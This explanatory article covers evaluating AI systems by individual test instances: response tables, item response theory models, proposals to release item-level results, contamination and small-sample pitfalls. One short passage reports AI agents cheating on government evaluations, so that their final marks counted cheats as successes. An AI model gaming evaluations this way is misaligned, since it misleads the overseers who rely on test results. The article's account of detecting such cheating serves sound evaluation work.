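# Judging AI systems by individual test instances rather than by one benchmark score

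## Response tables, averages and item response models

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to find out what AI systems can do and how they compare. Each test case, such as a photograph to classify or an exam question to answer, is one instance. The system being tested may be a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), a language model, or an agent that carries out a task over many steps. The result is usually an aggregate score, a single number that summarises many instances. Most often it is the share of correct answers, so a system that gets 8,000 of 10,000 questions right scores 80%.

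A score of 80% on a 10,000-question benchmark does not show which 8,000 questions the system answered correctly. Some researchers want evaluators to keep and publish the result for each question, and to analyse these results with statistical models from educational testing. Others reply that the single score already gives people most of what they need. The two sides disagree about how much information the individual results contain beyond the average, and even a very small example shows that they contain some.

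### The response table

A response table has one row for each system and one column for each instance. In the simplest kind, a cell holds 1 if the system got the instance right and 0 if it got it wrong. Here are four systems on six instances:

| System | Inst. 1 | Inst. 2 | Inst. 3 | Inst. 4 | Inst. 5 | Inst. 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| S2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4/6 |
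| S3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4/6 |
| S4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/6 |

S2 and S3 each solved four of the six instances, a score of 67%. But S2 failed on instances 4 and 5, and S3 failed on instances 3 and 6, so between them they solved all six, which even S1 did not do alone. A buyer whose work resembles instances 3 and 6 should prefer S2, but could not tell this from the scores.

Real response tables are much larger and have many missing entries. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 instances. A complete table would have about 71 million cells, so most are empty. Each dataset has results from between 11 and 252 models. Every benchmark run produces instance-level results like these, but evaluators routinely discard them once they have the average.

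Researchers in psychometrics, the study of mental and educational measurement, have worked with such tables for about a century. They call an instance an item and a system a respondent, and the names of several tools below come from that vocabulary.

### Difficulty and discrimination by counting

Two properties of an instance can be calculated from the table alone with simple arithmetic. They come from classical test theory, the older branch of psychometrics, which measures people by their total scores.

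The classical difficulty of an instance is the share of systems that solve it. The name is misleading, because a high value means an easy instance. Classical discrimination is the correlation, across systems, between the result on that instance and the score on all the other instances. It is high when the systems that solve the instance also tend to do well on the others.

| | Inst. 1 | Inst. 2 | Inst. 3 | Inst. 4 | Inst. 5 | Inst. 6 |
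|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of systems correct | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with remaining score | none | +0.82 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.85 | +0.30 |

Instances 3 and 5 have the same classical difficulty because half the systems solved each. On instance 3, the results of S1 to S4 were 1, 1, 0, 0, and their scores on the other five instances were 4, 3, 4, 2, which gives a correlation of about +0.30 between result and score. On instance 5, the results were 0, 0, 1, 1 and the scores on the other five were 5, 4, 3, 1. The correlation is about −0.85 because the two systems that did best on the other instances failed this one, while the other two solved it. The correlation for instance 1 is undefined because every system solved it.

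Leaving the instance out of the score makes a large difference here. Correlating instance 3 with the full score out of six raises the correlation from +0.30 to +0.69, because instance 3 is part of the total. In a benchmark of thousands of instances, the effect is negligible.

A negative correlation is a reason to check the question. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, gives two usual causes in school tests, which are bad wording and a mistaken belief common among the strongest students. A wrong answer key would also produce one. Removing instance 5 would break the tie between S2 and S3, leaving S2 with four out of five and S3 with three. But four systems are far too few to justify removing any instance. If S4 had missed instance 5, the correlation would be −0.10 instead of −0.85.

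The same ambiguity arises with larger numbers. In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues imagine an instance that only 10% of classifiers get right. These might be the most competent 10%, which would make the instance hard and useful, or a mix of good and bad classifiers, which would mean that success on it has nothing to do with competence.

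*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports the same calculation on real data, for 66 language models and 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects. For a few questions, it also divides the models into six equal groups by their score on the remaining questions and plots the share of each group that answered correctly. For one question with a discrimination of 0.84, the share rises from the weakest group to the strongest. For two others with discrimination near or below zero, some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on the question. A plot of success on one instance against the general strength of the systems is called an item characteristic curve, and item response theory begins by describing this curve with a formula.

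### The one-, two- and three-parameter models

Counts of correct answers are often not enough in educational testing, because candidates who sit different sets of questions cannot be compared directly by their totals. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, credit much of the foundation of item response models to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published the simplest of them in 1960, and to a 1968 book by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick. The statistician Allan Birnbaum set out the two- and three-parameter logistic models in 1968, but van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, traces the two-parameter version back to Lord's work of 1952, which used a slightly different curve.

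All three models give each system a single number, its ability, written θ (theta). They assume that a system's ability and the properties of an instance together determine its chance of solving that instance. Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, calls this the main assumption of the theory and admits that many real tests violate it. For example, a history test with questions on government, technology and the arts does not measure strictly one thing, but it may come close enough for the models to be useful.

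The three-parameter model is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that a system of ability θ solves the instance, and exp is the exponential function. The other three letters describe the instance.

The difficulty, b, is a position on the same scale as ability. A higher b means a harder instance and shifts the whole S-shaped curve to the right, whereas a higher value of the classical figure means an easier instance.

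The discrimination, a, sets how steep the curve is around b. When a is large, systems slightly below b nearly always do worse than systems slightly above it. When a is zero, the curve is flat and the instance does not distinguish between systems. When a is negative, the curve slopes downward and weaker systems are more likely to succeed, as on instance 5 in the worked table.

The guessing parameter, c, is the floor of the curve, the chance that a system of very low ability answers correctly. Random guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options succeeds a quarter of the time, so c should be near 0.25.

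Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plot an example curve with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 0.1. For a system of ability 2, one unit below the difficulty, −a(θ − b) equals 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.39, the probability of success is P = 0.1 + 0.9/8.39, or about 0.21. At ability 3, the exponential equals 1 and P = 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55. At ability 4, the exponential is about 0.135 and P is about 0.89.

The middle value, 0.55, is the chance of success when a system's ability equals the item's difficulty. That chance is (1 + c)/2, halfway between the guessing floor c and 1, whereas it would be 0.5 without guessing. The slope at that point is a(1 − c)/4, here 0.45 per unit of ability.

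Setting c to zero gives the two-parameter model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Fixing a at 1 for every instance as well gives the one-parameter model, which many writers call the Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

In the one-parameter model, all the curves have the same shape and differ only in position, so the model leaves out differences in discrimination. Baker's worked figures show how much these differences can affect the chance of success. For an instance of difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, a system of ability −3 has a 2% chance and a system of ability 3 has an 88% chance. If the discrimination is 0.5, the chances are 12% and 73%. Both curves pass through 50% at ability 1.

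Fitted difficulties usually match what a reader would expect. *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial on applying these models to language systems, lists estimated difficulties for film review snippets that a system must label as positive or negative. A snippet that calls a film the stupidest and most insulting of the season has a difficulty of −2.46, while one about "a sleepy afternoon rental" that "gets the job done", for which the correct label is negative, is at +1.78. The tutorial also describes a variant that replaces the floor with a ceiling below 1, for instances that even very able systems sometimes miss.

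### Estimating ability and difficulty together

An evaluator must estimate the abilities of the systems and the parameters of the instances from the response table. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values under which the observed table would have been most probable. To find the probability of the table for a given set of values, one takes P for every cell that holds a 1 and 1 − P for every cell that holds a 0, and multiplies them together. Multiplying is valid only under a second assumption, local independence, which means that once ability is fixed, success on one instance does not change the chance of success on another. Five questions about the same paragraph can easily violate this assumption, since a system that misreads the paragraph may miss all five.

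The task is easy when half of the numbers are known. Suppose the parameters of three instances are already settled: difficulties −1, 0 and 1, discriminations 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and no guessing. A test-taker solves the instances of difficulty −1 and 1 and fails the one of difficulty 0. Baker starts with a guess, θ = 1, at which the model gives chances of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.50. The procedure then corrects the guess by

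sum of a(u − P) / sum of a²P(1 − P)

where u is the actual result, 1 or 0. The correction is about −0.77, so the new estimate is 0.23. Another round gives 0.32, and the round after that barely moves it. The standard error is 1.23, so three instances hardly pin the ability down at all.

When abilities and instance parameters are both unknown, Birnbaum's method alternates between them:

1. Start with rough abilities, for instance from the number of right answers. Treat them as known and estimate the parameters of each instance, one instance at a time.
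2. Treat those parameters as known and estimate the ability of each system, one system at a time.
3. Go back to step 1 with the new abilities, and stop when the numbers no longer change appreciably.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each θ − b, and so every predicted chance, unchanged. In the two- and three-parameter models the unit is arbitrary too, because one can stretch the scale and shrink the discriminations to compensate. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale by convention, often by setting the average difficulty to zero, and an ability of 1.5 has no meaning outside the set of systems and instances that produced it.

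This procedure can be applied to the worked table with the one-parameter model, but instance 1 must be removed first. Every system solved it, so lowering its estimated difficulty always makes its column of 1s more probable, and no finite estimate is best. Instances that no system solves, and systems with a perfect or zero score, must be removed for the same reason. These removals can make others necessary. In one of Baker's examples, a table of sixteen people and ten questions shrinks to twelve people and eight questions. If every system failed on the same half of a very hard new benchmark, an evaluator would learn nothing about the relative difficulty of the instances in that half.

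For the remaining five instances, with the average difficulty set to zero, the method estimates a difficulty of about −1.12 for instance 2 and +0.28 for each of the others. The estimated abilities are about 1.47 for S1, 0.45 for both S2 and S3, and −1.48 for S4. S2 and S3 remain tied because the one-parameter model always gives the same ability to systems that answer the same instances and get the same number right, whichever ones they got right. Instances 3 and 5 also get the same difficulty, despite correlations of +0.30 and −0.85, because the model has no parameter that could reflect that difference. It gives S1 a 77% chance of solving instance 5 and S4 a 15% chance, but S1 failed it and S4 solved it.

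The two-parameter model can break the tie. With the instance parameters held fixed, a system's estimated ability increases with the sum of the discriminations of the instances it solved. S2 and S3 both solved instances 1 and 2, so S2 ranks higher exactly when instances 3 and 6 together have more discrimination than instances 4 and 5 together. If instance 5 has negative discrimination, answering it correctly lowers S3's estimated ability. That is sensible if the answer key is wrong, but unfair if S3 has a real skill that the other systems lack. We cannot tell which is true from the table alone. The table is also too small for this model, which would require estimating ten instance parameters and four abilities from twenty cells.

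Birnbaum's method also has a statistical weakness, which Chen, Li and Zhang explain in *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (2017). If the number of items is fixed, adding respondents does not make the item estimates converge to their true values, because each new respondent adds another unknown ability. Most psychometricians moved to marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, commonly the bell curve, instead of estimating each respondent's ability. Chen, Li and Zhang prove that a constrained version of Birnbaum's method recovers the chances of success, on average over the table, when the numbers of respondents and items both grow.

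AI response tables tend to have thousands of instances but only dozens of systems. Ability and difficulty play symmetric roles in the one-parameter model, so in these tables the weakness affects the ability estimates. The marginal approach treats the systems as independent draws from one population, but language models that share a developer or a base model are hardly independent.

Gaps in the response table do less harm to item response models than to averages. Livingston notes that not every test-taker needs to answer every item, as long as enough of them answer overlapping sets to link all the items, directly or indirectly. Once the instance parameters are estimated, an evaluator can estimate a new system's ability from a subset of the instances and compare systems that took different subsets.

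The number of systems is the tighter constraint. Livingston's rule of thumb from educational testing is at least 150 responses per item for the one-parameter model, 250 for the two-parameter model and more for the three-parameter model. Many experts would ask for larger samples. The MMLU analysis has 66 models, well below the lowest of Livingston's minimums. OpenEval has at most 252 models on any dataset, which barely meets his minimum for the two-parameter model.

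## The case for publishing and breaking down instance results

Item response models need results from many systems on the same instances. Few research groups can afford to run hundreds of systems, so they depend on other evaluators to publish what each system did on each instance. The best-known argument for publishing, though, is about safety. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argue that people cannot decide from an average where an AI system is safe to use. The article's sixteen authors include José Hernández-Orallo and Fernando Martínez-Plumed, who also worked on item response theory for classifiers.

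### What an average leaves out

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru described a program that labelled faces as male or female with an overall accuracy of 90%. A breakdown by sex and skin type showed an error rate of 34.5% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

The 90% score also depends on the mix of faces in the test set. Burnell and colleagues point out that the program would score much higher on light-skinned faces alone, with no change in its ability. On a hypothetical test set of only darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, the error rates above would give the program a score of about 90% if 27 of every 100 faces are women, 97.5% if 5 are, and 82% if 50 are.

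Averaging over many tasks also requires deciding how much each task matters. A simple average over BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, gives a sports-understanding task the same weight as a causal-reasoning task. Burnell and colleagues complain that evaluators seldom consider or explain such choices. This is a better argument for publishing task scores than instance results, since readers can apply different weights using the task scores alone.

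Other examples do require results on single instances. An AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists, but it missed several cancers that all six had found, and the researchers could not easily explain why. In a response table with one row for the AI and one for each radiologist, these cases are the columns with a 0 for the AI and a 1 for every radiologist, and nobody could find them from the seven accuracy figures alone. They give a hospital a reason to keep a radiologist reading the scans even if the AI is more accurate.

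Some problems don't show up even in the response table. An image classifier that was excellent at recognising ships and horses turned out to rely on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the photograph's source. In a table of 1s and 0s, its correct answers on watermarked pictures look like any other correct answers. To find the problem, someone has to look at the pictures, or label which ones have watermarks and compare accuracy with and without them.

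### Four guidelines, and how few papers followed them

Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers and organisations do four things:

1. Break down performance by features of the task that researchers expect, or have already found, to affect it. Explain how any aggregate score combines the results.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each instance with its features.
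3. Publish every recorded result for each system on each instance. This includes success or failure, response time, and any record of the steps the system took.
4. Publish information about each test instance, including its correct label and its annotated features.

The second guideline is the most demanding, because it changes how people build benchmarks. Developers commonly collect a large dataset and split it at random into a training set and a test set. If the dataset contains few darker-skinned women, the test set will too, and no later analysis can make up for the missing faces. Burnell and colleagues give an example of the alternative, a spatial reasoning benchmark that varied its concepts systematically. Systems did much worse on problems about boundaries than on problems about "top" or "bottom".

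To show how rare the third practice was, they cite a finding that only 4% of papers in top AI venues fully reported their results. The figure comes from *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), which checked 400 papers from two leading conferences, 325 of which described experiments. Among other things, it recorded whether researchers had shared the output of their experiments, such as the classes a program assigned. This was much rarer than sharing datasets, as about half of the papers shared some data. But the papers appeared between 2013 and 2016, so the 4% is a poor guide to what developers of language models do now.

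Burnell and colleagues attribute the reluctance to publish instance results partly to incentives. Researchers get little credit for cleaning and maintaining results, and many fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish a follow-up analysis first. Burnell and colleagues suggest that journals change their reporting guidelines, funders make releasing results a condition of grants, and each set of results get a citable identifier.

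### The 2026 call for standardised releases

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls on evaluators to publish instance results by default, in a common format, whenever it is legal and ethical. It focuses more on benchmarks that may not measure what their names suggest, whereas Burnell and colleagues were mainly worried about undetected weaknesses in systems.

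One of its examples is MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU meant to be harder. Models released after June 2024 nevertheless tend to score higher on MMLU-Pro than models from before November 2023 did on MMLU. The newer models may be more capable, the questions may have leaked into their training data, or the benchmark may have become too easy. Researchers can't tell which from the averages, but they can at least look for clues in individual results. A factor analysis in the same paper suggests that one test of simple deduction partly measures which animal a model tends to name.

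The paper's own archive, OpenEval, is meant to show that a common format is practical. Each record describes one instance and the responses of the models that attempted it, in several layers:

- **The instance:** the name and version of the benchmark, the original question, and the reference answers.
- **The response:** what the model produced, and the input in the exact form in which the model received it.
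- **The model:** which model answered, and with what configuration.
- **The scores:** one or more marks for the response, each with the metric behind it.

The record stores the original question separately from the input because evaluators often change a question before giving it to a model, for example by adding worked examples or instructions. Two models that answered the same question may therefore have seen different text. The record also includes the raw response, so another researcher can score it by a different rule without paying to run the model again. Researchers can add new models and scores as new entries without changing existing records.

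OpenEval includes results that other projects had already released, such as those of HELM, Stanford University's broad evaluation of language models. Burnell and colleagues had praised HELM for publishing instance results across its entire benchmark. Such an archive can grow only as fast as other evaluators release results or its own contributors produce them.

### What laboratories and leaderboards release

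*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format for evaluation results and a public repository to which anyone can contribute. By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 aggregate results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 different formats. Instance results go into an optional companion file with the prompts, outputs, reference answers and scores. For agents, the file can also hold the full record of tool calls. The project's software converts logs from three widely used evaluation programs and writes the companion file whenever the logs contain the necessary data.

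Most of the repository probably still consists of average scores. About 71% of its evaluation runs come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and papers usually report scores without the results for each test instance.

Batzner and colleagues also show how instance files can help explain differences in scores. They reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the new results with the official ones, instance by instance. On one benchmark, the two runs used different examples because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. On another, one model's official outputs were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. On a third, the runs agreed on roughly 92% of the scores, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the models' outputs. The averages alone would have shown only that some scores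 differed. The comparison did not always identify the cause, because the records lacked some details of how the official run had served the models.

Published results usually lack details of this kind. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 of them. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported results. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of them on average.

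Reuel and colleagues counted how often run settings were published, not instance results, so their figures do not update the 4% from 2018. But a developer that does not publish the temperature is unlikely to have published 10,000 individual answers. Two reviews of company documents also suggest that developers leave out details of their evaluations. Wan and Klyman (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, but that outsiders have trouble reproducing them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Its recommendations to the industry include providing example questions more often.

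Among leaderboards, HELM publishes instance results, while several others offer only limited structured data. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, now shows benchmark scores on its model pages. According to EvalEval, the coalition behind Every Eval Ever, a score there can link to the full record, including any instance data it contains.

For agents, a single result can be a transcript of many steps, and the final mark may be misleading because a table of 1s and 0s counts a successful cheat as a success. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes how the centre used AI tools to search such transcripts, and to find and fix cases in which agents had cheated on its evaluations.

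### Contamination of training data

Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a benchmark's questions, the model may score higher than it would on unseen ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department for industry and science, favours transparency by default but proposes that evaluators never share a test set in full. It adds that a developer can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce the risk substantially. The proportion needed is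 still under debate.

This objection is much stronger against some parts of a release than others. A response table with numbered columns reveals no questions, and it is enough to calculate difficulty and discrimination or fit an item response model, but nobody could use it to find a wrong answer key or a watermark. Publishing the models' answers along with their marks is risky if the questions are public and the answer key is secret, because every multiple-choice answer marked correct gives away part of the key. For benchmarks such as MMLU, whose questions and answers have been public for years, releasing model responses adds little new risk.

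*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that secrecy also contributes to contamination, because developers cannot filter out questions they do not know about, and outsiders cannot check whether the filtering worked. This is a reasonable answer for developers who want clean training data, but it does not help against those who are careless or want a higher score.

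The paper's more useful answer is to release instances in controlled ways. One is an embargo, where evaluators publish the instances after a fixed period, such as one evaluation cycle. This protects the questions while they are in use and suits benchmarks that regularly add new ones. But outsiders get the evidence late, perhaps after the developer has replaced the system, and the published questions are no longer safe for testing later systems.

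A held-out set stays secret for longer than an embargoed one. If a model does much better on the public questions than on comparable hidden ones, contamination is a likely reason. Defense One (2026) reports that a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already gives models unpublished data in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Held-out sets answer the contamination objection better than embargoes do, but they give up part of what Burnell and colleagues wanted, because outsiders cannot inspect the hidden questions and have to trust whoever holds them to find the faulty ones.

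Verified access is a compromise in which researchers register and agree to terms before they see the data. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but open publication increases the risk far more. According to the 2026 paper, nobody has yet shown how well any of these safeguards work in practice.

### The burden on authors

For evaluators who use standard software, the work involved is a weak reason not to publish instance results. By the time they calculate an average, they have already done the expensive part, generating the responses. They then have to convert, check and upload the responses, and the converters from OpenEval and Every Eval Ever make this easier. If they don't publish, anyone who needs the results has to pay to repeat the runs. Batzner and colleagues estimate conservatively that repeating just the runs in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars,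 not counting expensive items such as agent evaluations and human labelling.

The work involved is a better reason not to annotate instances than not to publish results. Labelling every face for skin type or every question for the skills it requires can take a lot of labour, and deciding which features matter takes expertise. Burnell and colleagues reply that evaluators can release results without labels and let others extract the features. Part of this extraction can now be automated. However, others can extract the features only if they have the test instances, which they can't get when the test set is held out.

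Converters also don't address an author's fear that somebody will find a flaw. Rules from journals and funders could make academics publish anyway, but they don't apply to a company that pays for its own research and announces results in a blog post. Burnell and colleagues propose only encouraging private organisations to share.

Someone also has to maintain the shared archives. The 2026 paper acknowledges that storage, corrections and coordination need continued funding, which a common format does not provide.

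### Privacy and dangerous content

Some instances are medical scans or other personal records, and others are questions about weapons or cyberattacks, where the correct answer is dangerous. Burnell and colleagues accept that evaluators cannot always release instance results, but note that medicine and psychology have made progress with sharing data despite serious privacy problems.

For dangerous material, ISED recommends that evaluators describe how they created and validated the dataset, include some invented examples, and share the real questions only with vetted recipients who need them. Readers can then see what kind of test it was, but they cannot check the marking. Registration does not solve the privacy problem either, since a researcher who signs an agreement may still have no legal right to see a patient's scan.

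The objection applies less to breakdowns than to publication. Without releasing any scans, a hospital can report how often a system misses cancers in women under 50, or how many cancers the system missed that all six radiologists found. But readers would have to trust the hospital's counts, and they could not answer questions the hospital had not thought of.

### False findings from small slices

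Breaking results down leaves fewer instances in each group, and small groups can differ widely by chance. Suppose a system answers 80% of a group of questions correctly. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 2,000 questions, the margin is about 1.8 percentage points. With 20 questions, it is about 17.5 points.

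The formula is unreliable for a sample as small as 20. A better method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 58% to 92% for 16 correct answers out of 20, and 78% to 82% for 1,600 out of 2,000. In ISED's example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right and the range is still 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 right may not be any better.

The problem gets worse when an analyst looks at many small groups. If a system's true accuracy is 80% on every kind of question and an analyst divides 2,000 questions into 100 groups of 20, each group has about a 3.2% chance of showing an accuracy of 60% or less (12 or fewer correct answers). On average, three of the 100 groups will look this bad, and the chance that at least one does is 96%. An analyst who reports only the worst group will therefore almost always report a weakness that does not exist.

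To guard against false alarms, Burnell and colleagues recommend large and varied sets of instances, a correction for the number of comparisons and, where possible, choosing the important features in advance. If the analyst names one slice before seeing any results, the risk of a false alarm falls from 96% to 3.2%. But choosing in advance does not help to find weaknesses that nobody expected, such as the cancers that only the AI missed.

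The analyst can search all 100 slices by correcting for the number of comparisons, but this makes real problems much harder to detect. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%, the analyst could flag a slice only if it had 8 or fewer correct answers. Suppose one slice has a true accuracy of 60%, so that the system makes twice as many errors there as elsewhere. The analyst would flag it only about 6% of the time. If the analyst had named that slice in advance and used the looser threshold of 12, the chance would be 58%.

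Adding instances helps most. With 200 questions in each slice, a similarly strict rule would almost always catch the problem, but 100 slices of that size require 20,000 questions. Better statistical models can also extract more information from the same data. NIST fitted generalised linear mixed models, which can account for variation between questions, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the mixed models measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques did.

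Sample size matters for held-out sets too. If a model scores 85% on 1,000 public questions and 78% on 100 hidden ones, the margin of error on the 7-point gap is about 8 points, so the gap may be due to chance. With 1,000 hidden questions, the margin would be about 3 points. The evaluator could then conclude that chance is an unlikely explanation, but would still have to check that the hidden questions were not harder.

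## Item response theory applied to classifiers

Training a classifier takes little compute, so a single laboratory can run dozens of them on the same dataset and record which instances each one gets wrong. The simplest use of the resulting response table is to average each column. The share of classifiers that get an instance wrong is called its instance hardness. This equals 1 minus the classical difficulty described earlier, so here a high value means a hard instance.

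In 2014, three computer scientists measured the hardness of more than 190,000 instances from 64 datasets, using nine learning algorithms. They chose the nine by grouping 20 common algorithms by how often their predictions differed and taking one from each group, to avoid near-duplicates. They tested each algorithm by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits a dataset into ten parts and tests each part with a model trained on the other nine, so that no model is tested on instances it trained on.

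At least half of the algorithms failed on 17.5% of the instances, and all nine failed on 2.3%. The main cause was overlap between classes, so an instance tended to be hard when many of its nearest neighbours in the dataset belonged to a different class. Instances outside the largest class were also harder, with an average hardness of 0.41, compared with 0.16 for instances in it. Removing the hardest instances from the training data raised accuracy for most of the algorithms.

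Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues objected in 2016 that this average does not show whether the few classifiers that solve a hard instance are the best ones. They did not expect item response theory to measure difficulty much better, since difficulty closely follows the share of classifiers that are correct, and they called the theory "an overkill" for that purpose alone. They wanted it to measure the discrimination of instances and the ability of classifiers.

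### The 2016 experiment

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used only random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The forests differed only in the number of trees, and ability rose smoothly with that number. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wanted a more varied set of systems for the 2016 study, so they trained 128 classifiers from 15 families, including neural networks, decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and support vector machines. They created several versions of most techniques by changing the settings.

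They then added seven artificial classifiers whose behaviour they knew in advance:

- Three random classifiers picked each class as often as it occurs in the data.
- A majority classifier always gave the most common class, and a minority classifier always gave the rarest.
- An always-right classifier and an always-wrong classifier used the true labels to succeed or fail on every instance.

No real classifier could work like the last two, but they show where the ends of the ability scale ought to be.

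The study covered nine datasets and presented detailed results for two. Cassini is an artificial dataset of 200 points on a plane, divided into three classes, to which the researchers added 10% noise. Heart-Statlog has 270 instances with 13 medical attributes each, and the task is to predict heart disease. The researchers fitted the three-parameter model to each dataset with Birnbaum's method.

By Livingston's rule of thumb, 128 classifiers are too few even for the one-parameter model. Several versions of one technique also tend to make the same mistakes, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated classifiers. Individual parameter values from this study are therefore rough, but the patterns the artificial classifiers revealed are large enough to take seriously.

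### Negative discrimination on mislabelled instances

On Cassini, 180 instances had positive discrimination and 20 had negative discrimination. Those 20 were exactly the noisy instances that the researchers had added.

This happens, for example, when a point deep inside the region of class A is labelled B. A good classifier has learned where class A lies, so it answers A and is marked wrong, while a poor classifier is more likely to answer B and get credit. One of the noisy Cassini instances had a fitted difficulty of −1.00, a discrimination of −1.57 and a guessing parameter of 0. With these values, the model gives a classifier of ability −3 a 96% chance of success and one of ability 1 a 4% chance.

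Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also describe a case in which this must happen. Suppose two instances in a two-class problem have identical features but opposite labels. A classifier that gives the same answer to both must get one right and the other wrong. Its chances of success on the two therefore add up to 1, so if one instance's curve rises with ability, the other's must fall.

The Heart results are harder to interpret. Some instances had negative discrimination even though nobody had added noise to the dataset, usually those in regions where the other class dominated. The patient in such an instance may have the wrong diagnosis in the records, or may have heart disease but the measurements of a healthy person. The researchers say they cannot be sure which. The Cassini results show that wrong labels can produce negative discrimination, but not how often negative discrimination comes from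 a wrong label. That frequency matters for finding faulty questions in language-model benchmarks.

### The guessing parameter and the number of classes

If the guessing parameter meant the same for classifiers as for students, it should be about one third on a dataset with three classes, or a similar figure that reflects the class sizes. On four plotted Cassini instances, it was 0.18, 0.71, 0.00 and 0.05.

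The random classifiers helped to explain this. The three Cassini classes make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the data, so a classifier that picks classes at random in those proportions is right with probability 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36. Based on each random classifier's estimated ability, the model's predicted chances of success, averaged over all instances, were 0.35, 0.36 and 0.36. The fitted model therefore reproduced chance performance over the whole dataset, although the floors of the individual curves were unrelated to it.

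Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that in machine learning the guessing parameter does not represent guessing and only gives the curve more freedom to fit the data. One reason is that weak classifiers do not behave like students guessing at random. The majority classifier always predicts the most common class, so it is right on every instance of that class and wrong on all the others. The always-wrong classifier has an accuracy of zero even with two classes, where random guessing would get about half right.

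Another proposed use of the random classifiers is to set the zero of the ability scale at their level. An ability above zero would then mean better than chance, and scores would be easier to read.

### Why the always-right classifier did not rank first

On both the Cassini and Heart datasets, many classifiers received higher ability estimates than the classifier that made no errors, because of how the IRT model treats negative discrimination.

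Suppose the parameters of ten instances are already settled and there is no guessing. Nine are ordinary, with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The tenth has a wrong label, a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of −1.5. Maximum likelihood then gives these abilities:

| Results | Correct answers | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all ten | 10 | 1.63 |
| Wrong on the mislabelled instance only | 9 | no upper limit |
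| Wrong on the mislabelled instance and one ordinary one | 8 | 2.10 |

The classifier with eight correct answers ranks above the one with ten. The always-right classifier's successes on ordinary instances are evidence of high ability. But at an ability of 1.63, its predicted chance of success on the mislabelled instance is only 2%, and a higher ability would make that chance even smaller. Its estimated ability is the value at which these two effects balance. If a classifier fails only on the mislabelled instance, its results match the model's prediction for a very able classifier, so no finite ability fits them best.

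When the researchers removed all instances with negative discrimination and refitted the model, the always-right classifier ranked first and the always-wrong classifier last. Some real classifiers reached almost 100% accuracy. The new ranking is weak evidence that the removal was justified, because if every remaining instance has positive discrimination, higher ability always makes a perfect record more probable. The always-right classifier must then rank first whether or not the removed labels were wrong.

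Martínez-Plumed and colleagues came to think their original expectation was mistaken. They argue that, in practice, a classifier with a perfect record was tested on a very simple dataset, overfitted (learned accidents of its training data as well as the real pattern) or had access to the answers. This is convincing for Cassini, where the always-right classifier repeated 20 false labels and a classifier that had learned the true pattern perfectly would have scored 90%.

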